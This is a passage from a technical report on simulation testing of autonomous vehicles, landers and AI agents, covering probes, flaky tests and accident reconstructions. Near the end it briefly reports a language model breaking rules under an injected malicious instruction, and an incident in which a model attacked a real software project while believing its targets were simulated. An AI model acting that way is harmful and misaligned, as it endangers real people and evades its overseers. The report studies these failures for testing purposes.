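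Long steps can also make a simulator miss a collision. With steps of 100 milliseconds, a drone 30 cm across flying at 20 m/s moves 2 metres per step. If the simulator checks for contact only at the end of each step, the drone can pass through a cable undetected. With steps of 10 milliseconds, it moves 20 cm at a time, less than its own width, so at least one check will detect contact with the cable.

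### Traffic that does not react

Many simulated tests replay recorded traffic. The other vehicles repeat their original movements whatever the tested car does, so if it drives more slowly than the car in the recording, the vehicle behind may run into it.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their simulator turns recorded drives into three-dimensional scenes with artificial camera and lidar data. They ran four driving systems through the same scenes twice, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that reacts. The reactive vehicles follow their recorded paths and speeds until something blocks them, then brake.

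In 656 pairs of runs, 195 runs under replay had a collision that was not the tested car's fault, compared with 9 with reactive traffic, a drop of 0.28 per pair. Under replay, 98% of these collisions were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Runs with an at-fault collision rose from 113 under replay to 139 with reactive traffic, but the increase was not statistically significant (+0.04 per pair, 95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). These figures therefore do not establish the claim in the paper's summary that replay under-counts the collisions a driving system causes.

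This experiment counts the tested car as at fault in a crash unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and gets hit from behind is therefore not at fault, even though its false belief caused the crash. Reactive traffic, which responds to the tested car, could hide this danger completely if the simulated driver behind always brakes in time. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

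### One test in several simulators

A failure caused by one simulator's physics may disappear in another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a lane-keeping system that drove the same 70-metre road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The paper calls a failure simulator-agnostic if it also occurs in other, equivalent simulators. Only 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were simulator-agnostic, compared with 70% when the search used two simulators at once.

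The result depends heavily on which simulators and driving systems testers combine. With BeamNG and Donkey, the share was 99% and 98% for two of the driving systems but 25% for the third. Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence when they have common parts. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies, so they may make the same mistakes, while BeamNG models bodies that deform. If only the most accurate simulator reproduces a real failure, testers who insist on agreement will discard that failure.

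Agreement is even rarer between simple and detailed simulators. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX, but nearly all the agreement was on passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. Between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator recurred in the other, depending on the driving system and which simulator's failures were used as the baseline. (The paper's text and figures are inconsistent about which kind of simulator produced more failures that did not occur in the other.) The team later took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In an emergency-braking scenario, 20% of the rerun tests failed.

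These disagreements can't all be blamed on physics. For Autoware, the simple simulator used a simplified model of the car's motion and gave the car the true list of objects, while the detailed simulator made the car detect objects with simulated lidar. To separate the two effects, testers could run the detailed simulator with the true object list. If a failure disappears, perception contributed to it. If it remains, the difference in physics is a more likely explanation.

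### Comparing the simulator with reality

Tests on a real track provide evidence that cannot come from a second simulator. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a digital copy of a test track in California. They simulated 1,294 versions of a right turn in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing, then repeated seven of them on the track with a pedestrian dummy and a real car running Apollo.

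Two of the seven tests had been unsafe in simulation. On the track, five of their eight runs were unsafe, including one collision. The other five tests had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe too. With only eight runs, the true rate at which tests that are unsafe in simulation are also unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. In one test, the car came no closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one track run. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres across five track runs.

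The safety rule also produced some artefacts. A run counted as unsafe if the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, a distance that was simple to measure. But the car's side is only 0.95 metres from its centre, so a pedestrian beside the car could break the rule while still about 1.5 metres away from its side.

Part of the gap came from the track equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand. The team therefore took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. On a scale that combines metres and seconds, the real path differed from the simulated ones by an average of 0.9 to 1.4 over the whole run, while the five simulations differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4. Randomness alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model the effect of a slight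 uphill slope.

The comparison can also start with real-world data. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a tool that takes the log of a real drone flight and searches for a simulated test that reproduces it. The tool then makes that test harder, so the difficult tests start from a flight that the simulator has already matched.

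Simulators that render sensor data need checks on the images as well. A common measure, FID, compares the overall statistics of rendered and real images, but similar statistics don't guarantee similar driving. Li and colleagues also compare the paths that a driving system plans from real and rendered images. For one system, UniAD, the paths differed by 0.41 metres on average. They mark a moment of a run as trusted if the car is close enough to the recorded route, and facing in nearly the same direction, for its object detection to work almost as well as in images rendered on the route. About 78% of moments were trusted, and 64% of the at-fault collisions with reactive traffic occurred in those moments.

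A collision in a moment marked as trusted may still result from the rendering. UniAD's detection score was 0.38 on real images and 0.27 on images rendered from the recorded route itself. The mark does not include this loss, because it measures only the further decline as the car moves away from the route.

### Runs that do not repeat

The five simulations of each track run differed even though their settings were identical. A test is called flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of the scenarios in a standard benchmark were flaky in the CARLA simulator. Only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky in the simpler MetaDrive simulator, but those tests used a different driving system. In CARLA, verdicts on the rule against hitting other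 vehicles were among those that changed most often.

Some randomness is deliberate, such as sensor noise or unpredictable drivers. Testers can repeat it exactly by reusing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. A seed does not control accidental variation, such as when a game engine runs several calculations in parallel and they finish in a different order. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists image rendering and communication delays as possible causes.

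The driving software can add variation too. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *DeFT* that Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but that the messages it receives arrive at slightly different times in each run. Apollo collided with a waiting car in 4 of 20 runs of one scenario.

Suppose testers using ground-truth substitution see one of those four collisions, replace a false belief with the true value, and rerun the test once. If the car passes, that is very weak evidence that the belief caused the crash, because the car would have passed 80% of the time without the change. Even 20 reruns may not be enough. If the original version crashes in 4 of 20 runs and the corrected version in none, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

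Testers learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them. They choose, say, 100 seeds and run the original and corrected versions once with each, so that both face the same traffic and sensor noise. Suppose 14 seeds lead to a crash only in the original and 2 only in the corrected version. If the correction had no effect, a split that uneven would occur in about 0.4% of such experiments. The two new crashes are worth examining, because the original error may have been cancelling out another error.

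Rerunning a test with the same random seed doesn't guarantee the same conditions. If the car brakes earlier after its belief is corrected, the simulator may draw random values in a different order, and the traffic then changes for reasons unrelated to the belief. Giving each vehicle and sensor its own sequence of random values prevents this.

Results can still vary by chance, so testers should also run the unchanged version twice with each seed and count how often the result changes. In *AETHER*, the collision result changed in roughly 5% to 10% of cases when identical runs were repeated. Switching off the component that repairs rendered images changed it in 10% of cases for one driving system and 15% for another, so much of that apparent effect could be noise.

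Testing the planner alone also avoids the noise. The DeFT tool uses recorded messages to reconstruct the exact input behind each of the planner's decisions. Huai and colleagues used it on the faulty decisions behind 658 collisions and reproduced them every time. Testers could change one belief in such an input and see whether the decision changes. They would still need the full simulation to check whether the new decision prevents the crash.

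## What if the agent's beliefs cannot be read directly?

The comparisons so far need a belief state that testers can read, such as a list of objects or an estimated position. An end-to-end driving network may not have one. It computes a path from camera images and the car's recent motion, and its intermediate results are activations, long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training adjusts the network until its paths are good, without reserving any of these numbers for a pedestrian's position. Testers therefore have no estimated position to compare with the true one, or to replace with it in ground-truth substitution.

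Some of these networks, such as UniAD, also output a list of detected objects. But the path may not depend on that list, so a correct list doesn't prove that the network planned with correct information.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small decoder that testers train to recover one fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a network registers an obstacle in its lane, they would:

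1. run the network on many simulated scenes, some with an obstacle and some without, and save the activations of one layer;
2. label each scene from the simulator's ground truth;
3. train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the network itself unchanged;
4. test the probe on new scenes.

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation *zᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

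*p*(obstacle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σᵢ *wᵢzᵢ*)))

A common score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that the probe assigns a higher obstacle probability to a random scene with an obstacle than to a random scene without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Testers keep the probe simple so that it can't do the perception itself. A good detector could find an obstacle in the camera image whether or not the driving network had registered it. If a linear probe can detect the obstacle from the network's activations, the network has already largely separated scenes with obstacles from empty ones.

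A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target. If every obstacle in the training scenes is on the same street, the probe may learn to recognise the street instead of the obstacle. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), which probes a driving network for commands such as turning, warns that similar correlations with the route may have improved its result.

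Probes can recover more than the presence of an object. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies them to a network's plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. Testers can compare the decoded predictions with what the simulated vehicles later do, but the measured error includes the probe's mistakes.

### An obstacle in the activations but not in the plan

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a probe to investigate why a driving model runs into stationary obstacles. The model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, receives the car's recent motion and images from four cameras. It writes a short text explaining what the car should do, then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The path generator starts from random noise, so the team sampled six paths for each situation.

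The researchers built matched pairs of scenes in the CARLA simulator. The two scenes in each pair had the same street, rendering and car motion, but only one had an obstacle. They used six kinds of obstacle, placed 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car. Because both scenes share a street, a probe cannot tell them apart by location. The researchers also tested the probe only on streets that were not in its training data.

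The probe separated the scenes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Yet 58.1% of the sampled paths entered the area of road covered by the obstacle. On six other streets with a different layout and appearance, 65.0% did. The obstacle had some effect on the plan. At 8 metres, most paths slowed almost to a stop, but too late to stay clear.

These figures come from an open-loop test. A car that replans as it approaches might still stop in time, so the team ran two closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. In the first, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the car's lane. The share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four without the vehicle to about four in five with it. When the vehicle was 8 to 24 metres away, the car could still have stopped by braking gently, at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s².

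An inserted vehicle might look unnatural and confuse the model, so the other closed-loop test used a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording. In one run this lead vehicle drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a point on its recorded path. Of 38 scenes, 24 required the car to brake. In those 24, the car slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13. It never hit the lead vehicle in the runs where that vehicle drove on.

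### Missing information or unused information?

A network can hit an obstacle because it has no usable information about the obstacle, because it cannot generate a safe path, or because the information it has affects the path too little. Cercola and colleagues tested for each cause.

| Possible cause | Test | Result for Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The network has no usable information about the obstacle | Probe the activations | An obstacle's presence is recoverable, with an AUC of 0.998 |
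| The network cannot generate a path that stops in time | Steer the path generator with the obstacle's exact position and size | The share of paths entering the footprint falls from 58.1% to 14.5% |
| The information has too little effect on the path | Add the obstacle and hold the other inputs fixed | The path changes, but 58.1% of paths still enter the footprint |

To define the effect on the path, the team compares what the network generates with and without the obstacle:

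Δ(*e*) = *D*(*q*(path | obstacle, *e*), *q*(path | no obstacle, *e*))

Here *e* is the car's recent motion (the same in both cases), *q* is the distribution of generated paths, and *D* measures how far apart two distributions are. If Δ is zero, the obstacle has no effect on the plan. In practice the team used simpler measures, such as how far ahead the path reaches and how often it enters the footprint.

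The steering in the second row is called guidance. The path generator turns noise into a path in small steps, and guidance adds a correction to each one:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + Δ*t* · *v*(*x*ₖ) − *η*ₖ∇*E*(*x*ₖ)

Here *x*ₖ is the partly formed path, *v* is the network's own change to it, and *E* is a penalty that grows as the path extends past a safe stopping point. The last term pushes the path toward a lower penalty, with strength *η*ₖ. The network's weights and inputs stay the same.

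The remaining 14.5% were all at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. The distance appears to be measured from the car's rear axle to the obstacle's centre, which leaves about 2 metres between the bumpers of two ordinary cars. Because the same generator produced a safe path when guided, at least three-quarters of the original intrusions were avoidable. In the closed-loop test with the stopping vehicle, guidance reduced collisions from 13 in 24 to none. This shows that the model can brake in time, but the guidance was always on and used the true distance, so the test doesn't show whether the model can detect when it needs to brake.

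Guidance resembles ground-truth substitution, but it doesn't correct any estimate inside the network. It acts only on the path, so it could make a model brake even with its cameras covered. Its success rules out the second cause in the table but gives no evidence against the first. The claim that the network had the information depends on the probe.

The team strengthened that claim by replacing the true distance with one decoded from the network's activations. On the new streets, guidance based on the decoded distance reduced intrusions from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% with exact geometry. So the activations contained enough information to stop the car in most cases, which the AUC alone could not show.

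On 120 recorded clips, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Some of this difference is expected, because a car's current speed largely determines how far it travels in six seconds. In 273 real moments with a stationary object somewhere ahead, the length of the planned path was correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). But most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so a good driver's path wouldn't depend on them either. The matched scenes are better evidence because the obstacle in them is in the car's way.

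The model's written reasoning had even less effect on the planned path than the cameras did. When the team turned a stopped vehicle sideways at 8 metres, the share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. This is an imperfect test of the text's effect, because turning the vehicle also changed the image and most paths at this distance already included hard braking. Still, testers can't assume that the text records the information the model used to plan the path. Another driving model, Senna, often mentioned the stopped vehicle in its text, but it chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases whether or not the vehicle was there.

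### Why decoding is not belief

An agent that runs a Bayes filter plans from its belief state, which is its estimate of the world. But in a neural network, a probe may recover a fact from activations that have no effect on the agent's path. Cercola and colleagues accept this limit and treat their probe as evidence only that the information is available.

The probe may also detect only that an obstacle is present, not whether it is moving. In the CARLA scenes, every obstacle was stationary and every comparison scene was empty, so a probe could score 0.998 just by detecting that something was there. When the team applied the same probe to the reconstructed drives in AlpaSim, it no longer separated dangerous scenes from safe ones. Retraining it on those images helped, but it still distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. In the closed-loop test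 with the vehicle ahead, the car had to recognise that this vehicle had stopped. Missing information may therefore explain some of those 13 collisions, and the paper's conclusion that the failure is "not perception" is better supported for the CARLA scenes than for this test.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either. The team first estimated the obstacle's distance from summary statistics of the activations, such as their average and maximum, and on the new streets the estimates were off by 3.3 metres on average. For the same network, a decoder that kept track of where in the image each activation came from reduced the error to 2.2 metres.

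One way to test what information a planner can use is to have it decode the network's activations. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* takes the activations that carry the plan at each of 33 points in a driving network, passes them directly to the network's own planner, and scores the resulting path. According to the paper, this measures whether the planner can interpret the activations, not whether a separately trained probe could recover the information. If a probe finds the obstacle in a layer's activations but the planner produces a bad path from them, the information may be present in a form the planner can't use.

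Testers can get better evidence of what the agent believes by changing its activations and rerunning the test. For example, when an obstacle is present, they can alter the activations just enough to change the probe's output to "empty road". If the car then speeds up, the altered activations affect its driving. If its driving doesn't change, the probe was detecting something the planner doesn't use. A large alteration may disrupt the network in other ways, so the car could speed up for an unrelated reason.

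### Learned world models and the earliest error

Some agents contain a learned world model, a network trained to predict what each action would lead to. It compresses past observations into an internal state *z*, then predicts the next state from *z* and a proposed action *a*:

*zₜ* = *e*(observations and actions so far)

*p*(*zₜ*₊₁ | *zₜ*, *aₜ*)

The internal state serves as the belief state *b*, and the prediction serves as *T*. The agent can use them to predict the results of several actions before it chooses one. But the agent learns both in training, and neither has to be in a form that people can read.

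Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, divide the operation of such agents into six stages:

1. data and observations;
2. state and memory;
3. predicted consequences of actions;
4. evaluation and planning;
5. action and control;
6. feedback and updating.

Their rule assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and treats later errors as its consequences. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has passed out of view, and its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and by the time the robot could correct the mistake, it's too late to stop. The rule assigns this failure to state and memory. If the model had predicted the collision and the planner had ignored the prediction, the rule would assign the failure to planning.

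In a simulator, testers can apply the rule by checking, in order, whether the obstacle was in the observations, whether a probe can recover it from the internal state, whether the predicted future contains it, and whether the planner counted it as a danger. The survey's minimum evidence for the internal state includes interventions as well as probes.

The agent's internal state is a likely place for information to be lost, because it compresses what the agent observes. Training often rewards the agent for completing its task, so the state may keep what the task requires and drop details that matter only in rare accidents. Wang and colleagues warn that a detail can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety. The agent's memory can also keep information too long, such as an object's old position after the object has moved.

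The rule classifies failures but doesn't prove what caused them, since the earliest error may be harmless. The survey partly addresses this by calling an error decision-critical only if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans are feasible or how they rank. Testers still need a rerun to confirm that the error caused the accident.

The choice of starting point also matters because the survey counts gaps in the training data as first-stage errors, so testers could trace almost any mistake by a learned model to data it lacked. They would need evidence that the missing data caused that particular mistake.

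Many failures also have no identifiable first error, because one network may perform several stages at once. When Alpamayo collided with stopped vehicles, the network may have lost the information that the vehicle had stopped, which would be a state error, or kept it but given it too little weight in the path, which would be a planning error. Wang and colleagues allow for such cases by leaving the cause unresolved or listing several candidate stages.

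### Comparing what a software agent saw, said and did

Language-model agents write down their reasoning, but as with Alpamayo, the text may not match what determines their actions. Testers therefore need to compare it with the recorded state of the environment, the agent's observations and its actions.

Suppose an agent has to delete temporary files. Its memory lists a folder as disposable, but someone has since turned the folder into shared storage. The agent checks the folder's contents, but they don't reveal the change. It then writes that the folder is temporary and deletes it. The environment's record shows that the folder was shared, so the agent's statement was false. The agent's observations show that it never received the information it needed to correct its belief. If the folder had contained a visible note about the change, the fault would be in how the agent updated its belief.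 If the agent had written that the folder was shared and deleted it anyway, a false belief would be a poor explanation for the deletion.

This example comes from *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026), which proposes that an agent track several possible versions of the situation and act only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, the agent first makes a quick check, such as looking up who owns the folder. In the paper's simulator, acting on the single likeliest version was unsafe in 41.2% of episodes, compared with 2.6% for the proposed method. As with the robot that remembered both possible floors, it helps the agent to store more than its best guess. The experiment used no language model, and the true situation was always among the versions considered, which a real agent can't assume.

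A simulator can make these comparisons automatically. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan medical evacuations. The monitor puts every message, observation, tool call and tool result into one stream of events, recording when each happened and who caused it. It then checks the events against a simulated world that stores where each patient's record is, which data channels are open and who has authorised what. The check does not use the agent's own account of the situation.

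The history matters because actions that are harmless individually can break a rule together. For example, an agent may open a data channel to a partner organisation, which is allowed, and later put a patient's record where that channel can carry it to people who have no right to see it. The log also needs accurate timing, because a single tool call can make several facts true at once, and recording them one after another would distort the check of any rule with a time limit.

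Kekatos and colleagues tested the monitor on 400 simulated missions with a simple rule-based planner that chose the fastest hospital and had no access to the rules on sharing records. Without the monitor, the planner broke a rule in 77% of missions. With it, each action first ran on a copy of the simulated world, and the monitor blocked any that would break a rule. The planner then broke none, but it delivered the record in 85% of missions instead of all of them. The 77% depends on how often the designers forbade the fastest choice. In a smaller test, the language model Llama 3.2 3B broke a rule in 1 of 12 unmonitored runs, and in 6 of 12 when the input contained a malicious instruction.

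The planner's world model lacked the rules, so a false or missing assumption is the obvious explanation for its violations. The experiment doesn't test this, because the monitor blocks actions without correcting the planner's assumptions. Testers could add the rules to the planner's input, rerun the same missions, and count the remaining violations.

### Agents that notice a change and still decide wrongly

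The world can also change after an agent has formed a correct belief. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on tasks such as finding a restaurant that suits several people. Traffic, weather and opening hours in the simulated cities change as the agent works. In one example, the right restaurant becomes unavailable and another extends its hours. The simulator records every query, answer and decision with the state of the world at that moment.

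On 149 tasks, the models succeeded 19.1% of the time when nothing changed and 5.7% when something relevant did. With unrelated changes added, success fell to 4.0%. The models made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time, so they missed many later changes. When only relevant changes occurred, the models observed all of them in just 14.1% of runs.

The table shows what happened in those runs. Zhou and colleagues give the 36.4%, and the other figures follow from their totals.

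| | Right final decision | Wrong final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the changes correctly | 40.3% | 36.4% |
| Did not report them correctly | 2.8% | 20.5% |

In 36.4% of these runs, or about 5% of all runs, the agent described the new situation accurately and still made the wrong decision. Some agents kept a plan that the change had ruled out, and others may have switched to another wrong one. This resembles Alpamayo's failure, in that correct information was available and the action didn't follow from it. In far more runs, the agent didn't observe the changes. A wrong decision also doesn't always mean that the agent failed to use the update, since the models failed about four-fifths of the tasks even when nothing changed.

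To separate these effects, the team gave three of the models every relevant update directly. The models' success rate was 21.9% with no changes, 16.3% with the updates supplied, and 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves. So about three-fifths of the loss came from having to find the information, and the rest remained even when the models had it. Part of that remainder may be because the new situation was harder to solve.

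Running the tasks again with the updates supplied directly tests whether poor monitoring of changes caused the failures. This comparison is stronger evidence than the team's breakdown of individual failures, in which language models read the records and attributed 79.4% of failures to poor monitoring of changes. By the attribution theorem, such records cannot in general establish the cause.

Rerunning an episode can also provide evidence that a false belief did not cause the agent's behaviour. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The attack caused no harm, and the model's reasoning had treated the people involved as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulator in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos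 5's behaviour* (2026). Telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. The model's false statement that the target was simulated therefore probably didn't cause the attack. This result is less certain because the model sometimes considered that the replay might itself be simulated.

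## What did real accidents reveal that testing had missed?

After a real accident, investigators have to reconstruct the true state of the world from recordings, wreckage and physics, then compare it with the estimates that the machine stored or transmitted. In four accidents between 2016 and 2023, they recovered enough evidence to show where the machine's estimates were wrong. The sources vary in independence. A US government agency investigated one accident, and an inquiry board with outside experts investigated another. For the other two, most of the evidence comes from the company involved or from a consultant it hired.

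### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the software's estimates in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 71 km/h, but the software immediately mislabelled her as a vehicle.

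| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
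| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software tracked her until the crash but never predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for that type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle was usually to follow its lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

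When the software determined that the woman was in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, a second rule delayed the response. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the software did not brake hard, because its design ruled out hard braking that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

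The recorded speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left when the delay began and needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in that distance. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9.0 m/s² on that road, so a stop was barely possible even if the brakes had worked instantly. The software also kept braking from increasing faster than 5 m/s² per second, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 56 km/h even without the delay.

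The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators also contributed, so the false belief was one of several causes.

Volvo and Uber each simulated the crash afterwards. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, against 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these runs show what early braking could achieve but not whether the system would have recognised her. Thatcham Research provided better evidence of recognition by testing a car of the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly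 before impact.

Uber's simulation used its software from six months after the crash. The new version identified the pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Both the labels and the path predictions had improved, so the simulation doesn't show which change would have prevented the crash.

The NTSB's technical account does not establish what Uber had simulated before the crash. But Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing mid-block.

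A simulated crossing could still have missed the fault. With ideal sensing, the label stays "pedestrian" and the software keeps the person's past positions. According to the NTSB, the software might then have predicted a crossing from the person's observed speed, so the car could have passed the test. To expose the fault, testers would have needed a perception error model in which labels change over time, or rendered sensor data that made the real classifier change its labels in the same way. This is an inference from the software's design, and the NTSB did not test it.

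### Schiaparelli, 2016: a negative altitude

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) lander built to test a method of landing on Mars, crashed there on 19 October 2016. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the inquiry board's findings.

The lander deployed its parachute at 14:45:23 UTC, at an altitude of 12 km according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). Just over a second later, it was swinging faster than its motion sensor could measure. The sensor flagged that it had reached its limit, a condition called saturation. While the flag was on, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, but it was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. By adding up rotation that had not happened, the software estimated an orientation that was wrong by about 165°, or nearly upside down.

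The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. For scale, a rate of 150° per second adds about 2° in 15 milliseconds and 165° in 1.1 seconds.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally with the wrong orientation still in memory. The error became dangerous after the radar switched on at 14:46:19. The radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to an altitude:

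*h* = *r* cos *θ*

Here *r* is the measured distance and *θ* is the estimated tilt from vertical. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a correct distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km, far below the ground.

A consistency check between the radar and the motion sensor failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from the radar, but the lander could not land without it, so they programmed the software to use the radar readings anyway. The software combined those readings with the wrong orientation. At 14:46:49 it released the parachute because the computed altitude was below the release limit. The thrusters then fired for only 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the expected duration as 30 seconds. The lander, still about 3.7 km up, fell for 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

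Before the flight, engineers simulated the landing many times with randomly varied conditions. Their parachute model left out pulsations in the canopy's area as it inflates at supersonic speed. The board found that these pulsations alone could explain the violent swinging. When NASA ran a more detailed model for the inquiry, the rotation rate exceeded the sensor's limit in a significant number of cases. The original simulations had also shown that rates above 150° per second were possible, but nobody followed up with worst-case tests.

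Testing of the motion sensor also had gaps. The main contractor, rather than the supplier, wrote the simulated version, and after delivery nobody tested how the real unit behaved at saturation. A separate test bench used real electronics, but engineers could not feed simulated motion into the sensor there, so tests of the full control loop excluded it.

The gaps in the two models probably hid each other. A better parachute model would have saturated the simulated sensor, but the lander would probably still have passed if that sensor's flag lasted the expected 15 milliseconds, since the board says a real flag of that length would probably have allowed a successful landing. Correcting only the flag would have made little difference, because the simulated parachute rarely swung hard enough to trigger it. Testers who changed one thing at a time could therefore have missed the problem, as they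 could with joint causes of a crash.

Testers could have exposed it with a cruder test that forced the simulated sensor into saturation for a second, whatever the physics predicted, and checked whether the software recovered. The board recommends a similar test for the next mission, with a simple oscillating force instead of a realistic parachute. The model of the control software was good enough for this. After the crash, simulations given the erroneous data clearly reproduced the lander's behaviour, according to an ESA statement in RocketSTEM's *Why did Schiaparelli crash during landing?* (2017).

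### HAKUTO-R, 2023: a correct reading rejected

Unlike Schiaparelli's software, which kept using a sensor that disagreed with its estimate, the software on HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace, stopped using one. On 26 April 2023, Japan time, the lander crossed the rim of the Atlas crater while descending towards a site inside it. The ground below dropped by about 3 km, and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129*, which draws on the company's press release and briefing, that the reading was correct.

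ispace (2023) explains what followed. The gap between the measured altitude and the lander's estimate was larger than the designers had expected. The software attributed it to a faulty sensor and blocked the altimeter's data from then on. The designers had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed.Discarding readings far from the estimate, as trackers usually do, works well against a brief glitch, because the next reading will be close to the estimate again. But if the estimate itself is wrong, the filter rejects every correct reading, and the estimate loses the data that could have corrected it.

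The descent otherwise went to plan. At the scheduled landing time, about 1:43 a.m., the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and ispace believes it then fell to the surface.

The cliff accounts for about 3 km of the 5 km error, and ispace's statement doesn't explain the rest. It may be due to drift, which tends to occur when altitude is estimated without an altimeter, but that is a guess.

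ispace had run numerous landing simulations. However, it changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and it concluded after the crash that the simulations had not adequately represented the terrain on the route. Of the four accidents, this one probably needed the smallest change to the tests. A simulated altimeter passing over a height map of the new route would have produced the 3 km jump. Even without a map, testers could have put an arbitrary cliff under the lander to see how the filter responded.

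### Cruise, 2023: a misread impact

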